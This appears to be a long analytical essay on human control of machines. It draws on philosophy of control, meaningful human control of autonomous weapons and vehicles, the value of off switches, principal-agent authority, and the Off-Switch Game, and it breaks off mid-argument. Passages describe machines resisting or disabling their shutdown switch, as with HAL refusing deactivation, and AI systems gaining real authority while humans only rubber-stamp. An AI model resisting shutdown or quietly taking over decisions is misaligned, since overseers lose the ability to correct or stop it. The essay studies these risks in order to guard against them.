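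The definition is less strict than it may sound. Michael Wheeler explains in *Autonomy* that, for Dennett, controlling a thing does not require controlling every force that acts on it. A footballer cannot control the wind but may use it to bend a free kick into the goal. People can even control something that governs itself by controlling the outside factors it reacts to, as when someone turns on a corridor's automatic lights by walking in. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, also separates control from causation, using the examples of remote control and ballistic trajectories. A gunner causes a shell to land where it does but cannot correct its course after firing, whereas the pilot of a model aeroplane can steer it until it lands. Voting for a machine that nobody can stop is more like firing the shell than flying the aeroplane.

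A defender of the contented user could rely on the word "normal", but that would make control easier to have the less a machine can do. Lights without a switch have two normal states, on when somebody is there and off when nobody is, and the lecturer can produce either by walking in or out. The defender could say that her inability to darken an occupied corridor doesn't count against her, because that isn't one of the lights' normal states. But when the lights at Minnechaug stuck, staying on became their only normal state, apart from pulled bulbs and tripped breakers, so on this reading anybody who wanted them on controlled them completely for 18 months.

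In *Republicanism* (1997), a book about freedom, the political philosopher Philip Pettit considers a slave whose master is so kind that he never interferes. The slave may do as he likes, but only because his master lets him. Pettit calls this domination, which he defines as having the power to interfere at will, whether or not one uses it. He has also taken up Isaiah Berlin's point that if being free meant only that nothing frustrated one's wishes, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Similarly, if approving of a machine were enough to control it, a university could give its staff control of their lights by persuading them that the lights were good.

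The defender has two replies to Pettit, and both have some force. The first is that a sensor has no will, so it cannot be a master, even a kind one. It limits what the lecturer can do as a wall does, and Pettit himself holds that only agents can dominate. But the sensor belongs to administrators, who do have wills and could cut its timer to thirty seconds tomorrow. The lecturer would have to put up with that, however pleased she is today. The second reply is that escaping someone's power is different from having power over something, since a slave who runs away doesn't thereby control his master. This shows only that being undominated isn't enough for control, and it doesn't answer the objection from Berlin's prisoner.

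Some machines might come closer to being masters themselves. *Impossibility Results in AI* lists four types of control, taken from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, which differ in how freely a machine interprets what a person wants. Under *explicit control*, it takes her words literally. Under *implicit control*, it applies some common sense to them, and under *aligned control*, it also tries to work out what she intended. Under *delegated control*, it does what it decides is best for her in the long term. A person with such a machine might be happier than anyone with an off switch, but unless she can end the arrangement, the machine is her master, though a kind one, and "delegated control" seems to mean its control over her.

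The most extreme form of the defender's position is the writer Sam Harris's remark that "a puppet is free as long as he loves his strings". Dennett accepts this, but only because he thinks that loving one's strings involves protecting them from people who would like to pull them. The love then matters because the puppet can act on it. The lecturer has no means of protecting the sensor's settings, however much she approves of them.

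Ze Shen Chin and colleagues raise a different difficulty in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals "that are not a foregone conclusion" and to achieve them reliably. By this definition, nobody can be in control of travelling faster than light, because the goal is unattainable, or of winning an honest lottery, because no one can do that reliably. Nobody controls the sunrise either. Many people want the sun to rise tomorrow and it reliably will, but that is a foregone conclusion, since it would rise even if they did nothing. The lecturer's lit corridor looks very similar, because she wants it lit and it is every day, but it would be lit even if she had never thought about it.

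The defender can answer that corridor lights need help and the sun does not. Somebody had to install the sensor, and it keeps working every time a person walks in. Chin and colleagues allow for this, because their definition requires "someone or something" to be acting, and they count the means people use to reach their goals as part of the arrangement. So the lights are not a foregone conclusion for a department that voted for them, since the corridor would otherwise have stayed as it was, but they are for staff who had no part in the decision. The same lights can therefore be under the administrators' control and not the staff's, which fits Chin and colleagues' view that control is always relative to somebody.

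There is still a problem about time. Before the vote, the outcome depended on the department. On the morning after the installation, the lights will come on whatever the department does that day, so perhaps they have become a foregone conclusion. The authors also require that those in control be able to change their goals as they go along, which seems to deal with the problem. The department still has some control because it can vote to remove the lights, not simply because it once voted to install them.

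### Four offices

The corridor case is complicated because each person is only one voter among thirty. In a simpler case, Amal, Beth, Carl and Dora each work alone in an office where a sensor controls the lamp. They all know how the sensor works and are happy with it. Amal and Beth chose their systems and can have them removed at a month's notice, while the university chose Carl's and Dora's and will not discuss its choice. Amal and Carl also have a switch that immediately overrides the sensor. Each of the four might control two things, the lamp at this moment and which system is in the room.

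| Test of control | Amal: say and switch | Beth: say, no switch | Carl: switch, no say | Dora: neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being content with the lights | Both | Both | Both | Both |
| Belonging to a reversible decision (the corridor argument) | Control | Control | Not discussed | No control |
| Being ready and able to intervene (Frankfurt's driver) | Both | System | Lamp | Neither |
| Guidance control | Both | System | Lamp | Neither |
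| Regulative control | Both | System | Lamp | Neither |
| Being able to get whichever normal state one wants (*Elbow Room*) | Both | System | Lamp | Neither |
| Reaching goals that are not a foregone conclusion | Both | System | Lamp | Neither |
| Being free of another's power to interfere (Pettit) | Yes | Yes | No | No |

A few of these entries depend on a generous reading. Carl has guidance control of his lamp only if leaving a switch alone for a reason counts as guiding the lamp. His office will be lit if he does nothing, but he has to press something to make it dark.

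Most of the disagreement about Beth, who is in the position of the corridor staff, is verbal. People who think she controls her lights mean the system, while those who deny it mean the lamp. If they considered the two separately, they would agree that she can get rid of the sensor but can't have darkness at four o'clock this afternoon. Fischer draws a related distinction between being "in control of" one's behaviour and having control "over" it, and keeps "over" for cases in which the person could have done otherwise. Two people who use the words differently could argue about Locke's man while agreeing on all the facts of his situation.

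The dispute about Dora could also be only about the word "control". Someone could use it to mean getting what they want and being glad of it, but they would then need another word for what Amal has and Dora lacks. It seems better to keep "control" for what Amal has, because that is what people worry about losing when they hand a task to a machine.

The four offices also help with the case that Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio left unsettled, in which staff voted for their lights and later came to dislike them. If Beth comes to dislike her sensor, she can still have it removed within a month, just as she could when she liked it. Her feelings change what she wants to do with her control, but not how much of it she has. While Dora is content, nothing she sees or does distinguishes her from Amal. The difference shows once the light bothers them, for example during a migraine, because Amal can turn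 off the lamp and Dora can only go home.

People who agree on what "control" means can still disagree about whether Beth or Carl is better off. Carl can darken his office whenever he likes, and by most of the tests he controls the lamp. But he has his switch only as long as the university leaves it on the wall, so by Pettit's test he is worse placed than Beth, who has to sit under a bright lamp this afternoon but needs nobody's permission to have a say over it next month. A department that could afford either a switch or a vote, but not both, could not choose between them just by defining control.

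A fifth lecturer, Eve, compares several sensors and picks one for good reasons. She does not know that the university has already ordered that model for every office and would have ignored any other request. Like the learner driver, she has guidance control of her choice, because she made it herself and for her own reasons, but she lacks regulative control, because she would have got the same sensor anyway. Fischer and his critics could agree on all these facts and still disagree about whether the blocked alternatives matter. If the sensor turns out to be a fire hazard and Eve had read the warnings, the way she chose it may well be enough to make her partly to blame, but it will not help her get the sensor removed.

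## Can limits set beforehand replace the power to intervene?

Eve may be to blame for her sensor even though she cannot get rid of it, but critics of autonomous weapons fear that a machine will kill someone and nobody will be to blame. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. To prevent it, Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 called in 2013 for *meaningful human control* over weapons, and people have since applied the phrase to cars, surgery and home heating. It means, roughly, the kind of human control a system needs for its use to be acceptable and for someone to be responsible for what it does.

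For several years nobody had a detailed theory of meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed one by adapting Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control to machines. They treat a machine as part of the process through which people act, and set two conditions for that process.

- *Tracking* requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people, and to the facts that bear on those reasons.
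- *Tracing* requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who understands what it can do and also understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects.

### Tracking and tracing

The idea of tracking comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that someone knows something only if they would not believe it if it were false. Suppose a man watching a tennis final goes to make coffee. While he is away, rain stops play and the broadcaster switches to last year's final, which one of the same players won. He comes back, sees her win the last point and turns off the television, believing she has won this year's final. She does later win the live match, so his belief is true, but he would have believed it even if she had lost.

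Machines can also be right by luck. An image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies was really responding to snow, which lay in the background of most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf. Tracking rules out this kind of luck by asking what the system would do if things were different. For a weapon, part of the condition might look like this:

If children are at the target, the system detects them and calls off the attack, and if there are none, it does not detect any.

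The system must respond to people's reasons, so that if the commander's reasons changed, its behaviour would change too. The contented lecturer's lights failed this kind of test. Tracking therefore requires more than endorsement, and designers can test for it by varying the circumstances.

Tracing also makes knowledge a condition on design. The person who has the knowledge need not be the user, but she must also accept responsibility. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that responsibility lies with the commanders, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Nobody means any harm, but no one person both knows the weapon's limits and accepts responsibility for it, so the weapon is outside meaningful human control.

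Designers can meet the two conditions by changing things other than the machine. A self-driving car that cannot cope with cyclists may still meet them if it has a lane to itself. Training also matters. A fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high is dangerous for a new crew, but they can rely on it once they know about the error.

Meeting both conditions does not make a system good. If a commander deliberately makes an unlawful attack with a weapon she knows cannot comply with the laws of war, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think she has meaningful human control and is to blame for what happens.

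Neither condition mentions stopping the system. Deactivation comes up only in a list, taken from the former war crimes prosecutor Dan Saxon, of things a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. Tracking does require the system to stop when people have good reason to stop it, but the system could do this without an off switch by detecting the reason itself, as it does when it recognises children. A person has to tell it only when its sensors cannot pick up the reason, as with a ceasefire that two governments have just signed. The theory leaves the relevant reasons to be decided case by case, so it also leaves open whether a given machine needs an off switch.

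### The car that refused to drive on

People's reasons can conflict, and a machine that responds to one may have to disregard another. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio (2019), in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, arrange reasons by how closely they influence what a system does. A driver's intention to turn the wheel is closest, her plan to get home is further away, and her society's laws and moral norms are further still. Near reasons tend to be simpler and closer in time to the behaviour, and distant reasons explain the nearer ones. She turns right to leave the motorway, leaves it to get home, and wants to get home for an early night.

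They then give two rules that a car could follow.

1. Respond to a nearer reason if, and only if, it does not conflict with a more distant one.
2. Respond to the nearest reason that the first rule allows.

They illustrate the rules with a man called John, who is going home late with his car on autopilot when he comes to an accident. He knows he has a duty to stop and help but doesn't feel like it. When the car slows down, he grabs the wheel and presses the accelerator. The wheel goes loose, the pedals stop working and the car pulls over. A voice tells him to put on his safety vest and offer help, while the car calls the emergency services.

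| Reason | Position | Conflict with a more distant reason? | What the car does |
|---|---|---|---|
| John's intention to accelerate | Near | Yes, with the duty to help | Disconnects the pedals |
| John's plan to go home | Further away | Yes, with the duty to help | Interrupts the journey |
| The legal duty to help | Most distant | No | Pulls over and calls for help |

A driver called Lucy is steering by hand in thick fog when she reaches the same spot. She does not see the wreck in her lane, and her car swerves around it. The rules override her steering too, but this serves her own plan to get home safely. John has no such plan, and his car overrides him on behalf of the lawmakers. Although his car may well be under meaningful human control, John himself has very little of that control.

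Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also apply their scale to a Tesla that was on autopilot when it hit a lorry in 2016, killing the Tesla's driver. The car would have braked if he had pressed the pedal, so it responded to his near reasons. But it did not respond to his wish to arrive alive, because it failed to detect the lorry and did not slow to a stop when he ignored its warnings to pay attention. They conclude that more automation can sometimes increase meaningful human control.

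The two rules are less reassuring when the command is to stop the machine, because such a command is about as near as a reason can be and almost any conflicting goal would outrank it. HAL could have cited the first rule when it refused to let the crew deactivate it, because the mission was the more distant goal. It could not have used the rule to justify killing them, since the law against murder is more distant than any mission. A designer could avoid such refusals by treating people's authority to stop the machine as one of the most distant norms. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio would allow that, since they offer the rules only as an example and say other policies could give users more freedom, but whoever ranks the reasons would then decide whether the user has an off switch.

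### When the reasons do not settle the matter

Even a well-chosen ranking leaves it unclear what counts as a person's reason. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, distinguishes the considerations that favour an action from those that motivate someone to do it. A woman who takes an umbrella because she wrongly expects rain has a motive but no good reason. Veluwenkamp argues that systems should track good reasons, since an addict also acts on her motives but cannot act on her good reasons for giving up the drug. This fits the theory of responsibility that tracking came from, but it gives the user less control over the machine. A system that ignores the user whenever she is mistaken comes close to Yampolskiy's delegated control, in which the machine decides what is best for her.

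Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, gives the example of a gambling addict who tells his car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. It is a terrible decision, but it is far from obvious that the car should refuse. Kozlovski's main criticism comes from decision theory. If a system is to act on the balance of reasons, the reasons have to point somewhere, and there are normally three possibilities:

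The rule is to choose the better of A and B, or to pick one at random if they are equally good.

Many choices fit none of these. The philosopher Joseph Raz gives the example of a person choosing between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither career need be better, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary for lawyers would make law the better choice, and it usually wouldn't. Kozlovski thinks that an officer deciding how to deal with a mutiny often faces the same kind of choice, and that more information or computing power would not help.

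According to Kozlovski, the scale of near and distant reasons needs a unit of measurement that may not exist. This seems too harsh, because Mecacci and Santoni de Sio's rules use only the order of the reasons. But the order cannot settle a conflict between two equally distant reasons. Suppose John's passenger is having a heart attack. John then has duties to help the people in the wreck and to get his passenger to hospital, and the rules do not determine which way the car should go.

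The same problem affects tracing. Suppose software advises a doctor to give an organ to one patient rather than another when the reasons favour neither. If it explains only that the chosen patient is younger, the doctor still cannot say why this outweighed everything in the other patient's favour, so she can hardly answer for the choice. Kozlovski describes two ways to decide such cases. People can stipulate a more precise version of a vague standard, or, as the philosopher Ruth Chang proposes, they can commit themselves to one option and so give themselves a new reason for it. Designers could build in a stipulation beforehand, but commitment seems to need a person at the moment of choice, which would be a reason to keep somebody involved.

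*Operationalising Meaningful Human Control for Reason-Responsive Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles* (Suryana, 2026) gives this worry some support. Experts Suryana interviewed said that reasons in everyday traffic depend on context and often apply at the same time, unlike a list of fixed values. His simulator experiments also showed that data on how people drive can reveal some aspects of tracking but cannot establish tracing. This makes sense, because a driver who understands her car may brake at the same moment as one who is just lucky. One of the propositions Suryana defended with his thesis is that nobody will ever hear a system described as "fully under meaningful human control".

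### Weapons that nobody can call back

Off-the-loop weapons select and attack targets on their own after launch. In *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, Wood (2026) argues that they can still be under meaningful human control if people set suitable limits beforehand and a human decides on each deployment.

One of his examples is an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, sound and vibrations in the ground. It can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. A commander who knows this can limit the weapon's possible actions in several ways.

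- *Place.* She can keep it away from farms and building sites. Its range is also a limit, since a weapon that can travel five miles will not attack a city fifty miles away.
- *Time.* She can launch it at night, when farmers are probably not out on their machines but enemy tanks may still be in the field, and set it to deactivate itself after an hour.
- *Target.* She can require all its sensors to agree before it attacks, add a camera, or load a list of markings that it must never strike.

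Wood borrows a distinction between the policy loop, in which people set the rules, and the firing loop, in which the machine carries them out. He thinks people only need to be in the policy loop. The corridor staff and the political leader who approved the drones are in a loop of that kind too, but Wood's commander is better placed than either because she makes a new decision for each launch and knows the place, the hour and the kind of target.

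A weapon used like this is what Wood calls a *will-extending* system. Its user decides what she wants, understands the machine well enough to foresee roughly what it will do, and uses it to carry out her decision. With a *will-offloading* system, people let the machine decide. Wood's example is software that recommends targets to military staff. A human approves every strike, but someone who trusts the software more than himself is just passing on its recommendations. So people may control a weapon without being able to stop it, and approving every strike may not be enough to give them control.

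The distinction depends on both what a system is and how people use it. Wood accepts that good design and training can keep recommendation software from replacing its users' judgement. By the same reasoning, a commander who launches an anti-tank weapon on its default settings has left much of the decision to whoever chose those settings.

### Wood's thermostat

Wood thinks the tracking condition is too strict, and he uses his office thermostat, which he sets to 72°F (about 22°C), as an example. A colleague who may fall ill in a cold room is coming to a meeting, which gives Wood a moral reason to turn up the heating. The thermostat cannot respond to that reason, yet he still controls it.

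Wood then imagines a more advanced thermostat, which senses how warm he feels and uses machine learning to improve. On the day of the meeting he is wearing a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room. Wood says that he still controls it, even if he can change the settings only early in the morning. If his colleague suffers, Wood considers himself at fault, perhaps because he forgot about the visit.

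Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven have a good reply to the first case. They use "system" to mean the people as well as the device, and the man in the office could have responded to his colleague's illness even though his thermostat could not. They also agree with Wood that control does not require a decision close in time to the attack. They allow that future autonomous weapons might count as controlled if people restrict them to the right operations, though they doubt that commanders will always understand the weapons well enough. Wood also insists on competence, so the two sides are closer than his criticism suggests.

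The second case works only because Wood could have thought of the visit in the morning. Suppose instead that his colleague rings at noon to say that he is coming at one. The room will be too cold, and Wood could lend him the sweater but cannot adjust the thermostat. At eight o'clock Wood controlled what the thermostat would do all day, and by noon he had lost that control without making any mistake.

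The clever thermostat is also hard to reconcile with a restriction that Wood places on weapons. He excludes weapons that learn in the field because he assumes that humans have ultimate control over the programs a machine runs. Applied to thermostats, the same restriction would exclude one that kept learning in his office.

### Why critics want control to continue

The phone call at noon is the kind of event that worries Wood's opponents. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) start from two premises. The first is that people broadly consider it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control. The second is that someone who presses a "fire" button because a computer indicates they should, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not have control in any substantial sense. Wood would accept the second premise,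 since it describes his officer who defers to the software.

They disagree about what else control requires. Article 36's summary of the paper lists four elements:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the context
- timely human action and the potential for timely intervention
- accountability to a certain standard

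An off-the-loop weapon could have most of this, but nobody can intervene after launch. The paper also calls for control before, during and after use. Article 36's *The United Kingdom and lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2016) calls for meaningful human control over every individual attack.

Wood calls this kind of requirement a ban in disguise. He is right that it would rule out some existing defences against missiles, which have to react too fast for a person to approve each shot, but the ban is hardly disguised, because Article 36 openly supports a prohibition. He also quotes a later statement by Roff that meaningful human control concerns the processes and rules that humans create and govern, and was never about direct physical control of weapons. That sounds much like Wood's own policy loop.

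Other critics ask for different amounts of control in different circumstances. Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini, whose work Calvert (2025) summarises in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, want a human to act as a fail-safe, to be accountable and to exercise moral agency. They describe three policies. Under *boxed autonomy*, a person confines the weapon to set limits. Under *supervised autonomy*, people monitor it throughout and intervene when necessary. Under *denied autonomy*, a human controls every critical event. They later proposed if-then rules that match the kind of human control to a weapon's mission, its location and how it works. Boxed autonomy is close to what Wood recommends, but a human who cannot act once something has gone wrong is of little use as a fail-safe.

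The political theorist Elke Schwarz doubts that people caught up in fast automated systems can exercise moral judgement properly, which suggests that supervision may be weaker than it looks. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp deny that responsibility gaps exist and think the real danger is a *control gap*, in which a machine lacks the control needed to keep its risks morally acceptable. This matters here because Wood says a great deal about who is responsible, but knowing whom to blame does not protect the people the weapon endangers.

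The critics' best argument is that limits are predictions based on what the commander knew at launch, and that knowledge goes out of date while the weapon is still searching. Wood compares autonomous weapons with grenades and bullets, which also do things their users cannot take back. But a grenade explodes within seconds, so little can change before it does. Wood accepts that people need to take more precautions as the time and distance between release and impact increase. The Australian Army Research Centre's *Autonomous weapon systems, international law and meaningful human control* similarly links the accountability gap to complex systems that operate for long periods. Wood's example of the anti-tank mine supports his critics more than him, since a mine can outlast the war it was laid for.

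### What can change after launch

Suppose that a commander sends Wood's anti-tank weapon to one square on the map for an hour. Before the launch, her wishes decide what happens:

She wants an attack → the weapon goes.
She does not want an attack → the weapon stays.

Twenty minutes later, they make no difference:

She wants the attack to continue → it continues.
She wants it to stop → it continues.

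Wood writes that such systems can be "utterly outside of human control" during a deployment, yet that their deployers have clear lines of control over them. Both can be true because the commander decides whether, where and for how long the weapon operates but cannot control what it does in the remaining forty minutes. How much this lack of control matters depends on what happens in that time.

| What changes | Limits set beforehand | A stop command |
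|---|---|---|
| The enemy tanks drive into a town outside the square | The weapon does not follow them | Nobody needs it |
| A farmer brings out a bulldozer at night | The late hour made this unlikely, but the weapon may attack | Works if someone sees the bulldozer in time |
| A tank crew climbs out to surrender | No help unless the sensors can recognise a surrender | Works if someone is watching |
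| The two sides agree to a ceasefire | Help only when the hour runs out | Works if the order gets through |
| The enemy jams the radio link | Still work | Fails |

Limits do best against changes that the commander could foresee, and they go on working when nobody is watching. A stop command can deal with things she never thought of, but it needs a working link and a person who notices the problem. Some rough arithmetic shows how far one can make up for the other. Suppose that about once in every 100 hours, at random, something happens that ought to make her call off the attack. The chance of at least one such change in a deployment of *t* hours is

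1 − e^(−t/100)

which comes to about 1% for one hour and 81% for a week. Now give the week-long weapon a stop command, and suppose that its operators catch nine changes out of ten in time. The first change either leads them to end the mission or gets past them, so the chance that the weapon fights on when it should have stopped is 81% × 0.1, or about 8%.

The numbers are invented, but they show that an hour without a stop command can be safer than a week with one. This supports Wood's view that limits may do more good than supervision. But the one-hour limit gives his commander no control over the weapon if the 1% risk materializes, and adding a stop command would cut her risk to about 0.1%.

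Of Wood's limits, the time limit comes closest to replacing an off switch. A weapon that deactivates itself after an hour needs a new human decision before it can fly again, so it will stop within an hour of a ceasefire even if no order can reach it. As with the department's vote, the limit's usefulness depends on how much the machine can do in the meantime. An hour's delay would be trivial in the corridor but far too long for a tank crew trying to surrender.

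## How much is an off switch worth to someone who does not understand the machine?

Adding a stop command to the anti-tank weapon cut the commander's risk sharply because its operators were expected to catch nine changes out of ten. If they had noticed nothing, they would never have sent the command, and sending it at random would have called off good missions along with bad ones. A switch lets people act on what they know, so its value depends on what they can find out and when.

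### The florist's orders

Suppose that a florist has software that orders her stock every morning. On 90% of mornings the order is sensible and earns her $10. On the other 10% it is badly wrong and loses her $100. Without any way to cancel an order, she makes on average

0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−100) = −1

so the software costs her a dollar a morning. Now give her a cancel button, and suppose that a cancelled order neither earns nor costs anything.

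| How she uses the button | Bad orders cancelled | Good orders cancelled | Average per morning |
|---|---|---|---|
| She never presses it | None | None | −$1 |
| She recognises every bad order | All | None | $9 |
| She recognises half of the bad orders | Half | None | $4 |
| She tosses a coin | Half | Half | −$0.50 |
| She cancels everything | All | All | $0 |

If she tosses a coin to decide whether to press the button, she stops as many bad orders as she would by recognising half of them, but she ends up $4.50 a morning worse off because she also stops half of the good ones. Tossing a coin is slightly better than having no button, but only because she uses bad software half as often, and she would do better still to stop using it.

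If she cancels a share *h* of the bad orders and a share *f* of the good ones, her average is

−1 + 10*h* − 9*f*

and the button is worth having only if this comes to more than zero, which she could get by ordering nothing. She doesn't have to be very accurate. If she catches 90% of the bad orders but also panics over half of the good ones, she still makes $3.50 a morning, even though five out of every six orders she cancels are fine. A bad order costs ten times what a good one earns, so she can afford a lot of false alarms.

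That changes if cancelling an order costs $20. The florist who recognises half of the bad orders pays this fee on one morning in twenty, so her average falls from $4 to $3. The florist who tosses a coin pays it on about half of all mornings and loses $10.50 on average.

If she understands the software but has no cancel button, her understanding helps her only before the order goes out, while she can still decide not to send it. The next table assumes that cancelling is free again and that she uses the software only when she expects to gain from it.

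| When she can tell a bad order from a good one | No button | Button |
|---|---|---|
| Never | $0 | $0 |
| After it goes out but before it is final | $0 | $9 |
| Before it goes out | $9 | $9 |

The button makes a difference only if she learns something after sending the order and before the deadline for cancelling it. Wood learned something in that interval, when his colleague rang at noon, but he had no way to use it. The eight people in Meier and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, had working keys but never figured out which one to press.

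### Knowing that something is wrong

The florist can recognise a bad order, such as four hundred lilies on a wet Tuesday in January, without knowing how the software arrived at it. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (Critch and Krueger, 2020) distinguishes three abilities that people need when they delegate to an AI system.

- *Comprehension* is the ability to understand how the system works and what it will do.
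- *Instruction* is the ability to convey to the system what it should do.
- *Control* is the ability to keep or regain control of a situation involving the system, especially when comprehension and instruction have failed.

They use "control" for actions such as shutting a system down, repairing it or dismantling it. A broader definition, the capacity to make a machine behave as one wants, would also include a good deal of instruction. They admit that pulling the plug could be called an instruction that the laws of physics carry out, but they think it deserves separate treatment because it can override anything a person types on the keyboard.

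On this view, people need an off switch most when they no longer understand the machine. That also seems to be when the switch is worth least to them, but the florist's case shows that this is only partly true. She may not understand the software at all, yet the button is still worth up to $9 a morning to her if she can see that an order is wrong.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) illustrates the same point with a simulation. A software agent had learned an efficient route across a grid, and the researchers then put lava in its way. Its simulated human supervisor had no information about the agent's destination and, when it intervened, picked at random among the moves that did not lead into lava. The agent learned to ask for help near the lava, the supervisor learned to step in there, and the agent completed its task without any safety violations.

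Lava is easy to recognise, but a wrong dose of a drug may look much like the right one. A nurse cannot tell them apart from the number on the pump alone. She also needs to know something about the patient or how the pump calculated the dose. A switch is therefore worth most to an uninformed user when the machine's mistakes are visible before they do much harm, as when a lawnmower heads for a flowerbed.

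Even a user who sees the mistake may be unable to stop its effects. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, a 2026 failure-mode analysis, the simple case for an off switch assumes that people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt it without creating a greater hazard. Other people and systems may already have acted on the machine's output. The florist can cancel her order, but if the grower has cut the lilies, somebody still has to pay for them.

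### Who really decides?

A person who must approve each of a machine's proposals formally has more power than the florist, since nothing happens without that person's approval. Economists have long studied managers in this position. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, call the right to decide *formal authority* and effective control over decisions *real authority*. Shareholders, for example, have formal authority over a board of directors but often little real authority, and top executives often rubber-stamp the projects of the divisions below them.

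In their model, a principal, such as a chief executive, has the right to choose a project, and an agent, such as a division manager, looks for one on her behalf. The projects all look alike until somebody investigates. Some are so bad that a person who hasn't investigated would rather choose no project than pick one blindly.

1. With probability *E*, the principal learns what every project is worth. She picks her favourite, which gives her a benefit *B*.
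2. If she learns nothing, the agent may still be informed, with probability *e*. He proposes his own favourite and she approves it. On average, it gives her a fraction *α* of what her own favourite would have.
3. If neither of them learns anything, there is no project and no benefit.

Before subtracting the cost of her own investigation, the principal can therefore expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*eαB*

Take a manager who is informed about 20% of decisions and uses software that is informed about 90% of them. Let *α* be 0.8 and *B* be 100. Her expected benefit is

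0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 = 20 + 57.6 = 77.6

She benefits from this, but the software decides 72% of cases and she decides 20%. In the remaining 8%, nothing happens. Her signature is on every project, which may make her feel that she is in control, but for most of them she has only formal authority.

The same model shows how much her right to decide is worth. If she gave it up, the software would choose whenever it was informed, and it would take her suggestion only when it was not. Her benefit would then be 0.9 × 0.8 × 100 + 0.1 × 0.2 × 100, or 74. Keeping the right gains her 3.6, and in general, if both sides stay as well informed as before, it gains her

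*Ee*(1 − *α*)*B*

As Aghion and Tirole point out, authority matters only when both sides are informed. If *E* is zero, the right to decide is worth nothing, however large *B* is. It is also worth nothing if *α* is 1, because both sides would always choose the same project.

Aghion and Tirole call *α* congruence. In a simple version of their model, it is the probability that the same project is best for both. It corresponds well to well-founded endorsement, since a high *α* gives the manager a sound reason to be content with the software's choices. But *α* measures how well those choices serve her, regardless of her opinion of them. Suppose she believes that *α* is 0.8 when it is really 0.1. She keeps approving proposals, but her expected benefit is only 27.2, and her right to decide is worth 16.2 instead of 3.6. The manager whose approval is least justified therefore has the most to lose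 by giving up her veto.

One of the model's main arguments for giving up authority is that an agent who fears being overruled will put less effort into finding good projects. This argument doesn't carry over well to machines, because software does not usually need authority as an incentive.

The basic model also leaves out the danger of harm, which is why people want off switches. An uninformed principal can safely approve whatever an informed agent proposes, because his favourite project never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole add a project that would harm her. If the agent can give her evidence she can check, she can refuse to approve anything until he has ruled out the harmful project. The veto is then useful even to a principal who starts out knowing nothing, because she can use it to get information. She could do the same with software only if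 its explanations were evidence she could check.

A different arrangement in their paper, *contingent delegation*, is closer to an off switch. The agent may start a project without permission, and the principal may stop it later at some loss to herself. She stops it only when that loss is smaller than the one she avoids, so she tolerates many small mistakes and intervenes in the large ones. She must still be able to tell large mistakes from small ones.

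How often she knows depends partly on how much else she has to do, because a principal who oversees too many activities has little time to investigate any of them. Company directors who wait for the annual report before getting involved usually have to accept it, as do outside examiners who first look at a thesis when it arrives. Mateescu (2026), in *Legitimate Delegation and the Preservation of Human Agency in Trustworthy Agentic AI*, warns that people who repeatedly delegate an activity may lose the ability to supervise it. If the manager's *E* fell from 0.2 to 0.05 in this way, she would have the same right to decide, but it would be worth 0.9 instead of 3.6.

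Other recent work applies the distinction directly to AI. According to *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a system that chooses which options managers see and how to present the trade-offs between them can gain real authority even if the managers sign off on every decision. *Adaptive AI Delegation under Uncertainty* (2026) proposes that an organisation should keep adjusting an AI model's authority as it learns more about the model. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, this might stop a manager from relying for years on a mistaken estimate of *α*.

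### Why a machine might leave its switch alone

The florist's button worked whenever she pressed it. A more capable machine might be able to disable its switch, and almost any goal could give it a reason to, because, as the computer scientist Stuart Russell has pointed out, a machine that is off cannot finish its task.

Russell and three colleagues looked for conditions under which a machine would have a reason to keep its switch working. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, describe a robot that wants to do whatever is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an action worth *U* to her. She knows *U* and the robot does not. The robot can

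- act at once and bypass her,
- tell her what it plans and wait, so that she can either allow the action or switch the robot off, or
- switch itself off, which is worth 0.

With the florist's numbers, the robot assigns a 90% probability to *U* being 10 and a 10% probability to it being −100. Acting at once is worth −1 on average. Waiting is worth 9, because a rational human will allow the action when it is good for her and stop it when it is bad. The robot's next best option is to switch itself off, which is worth 0, so it gains 9 by leaving the switch alone. The button was worth the same amount to a florist who recognised every bad order.

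The argument still works if the robot is 99% sure that the action is good. Acting at once is then worth 8.9, and waiting is worth 9.9. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational human is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way. If she switches it off, the robot learns that the action would have been bad for her, so the correction serves its own goal.

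This depends on the human's choice telling the robot something about *U*. If lightning were as likely to hit the switch in good cases as in bad ones, the robot would have no reason to leave it exposed. Real people fall somewhere between a perfect judge and lightning. To represent them, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the human allows the action with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−*U*/*β*))

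where *β* measures how erratic she is. At *β* = 10, she allows an action worth 10 about 73% of the time and almost always stops one worth −100. As *β* grows, her choices approach the toss of a coin. Applying this rule to the florist's numbers gives the following gains from waiting, compared with the best alternative.

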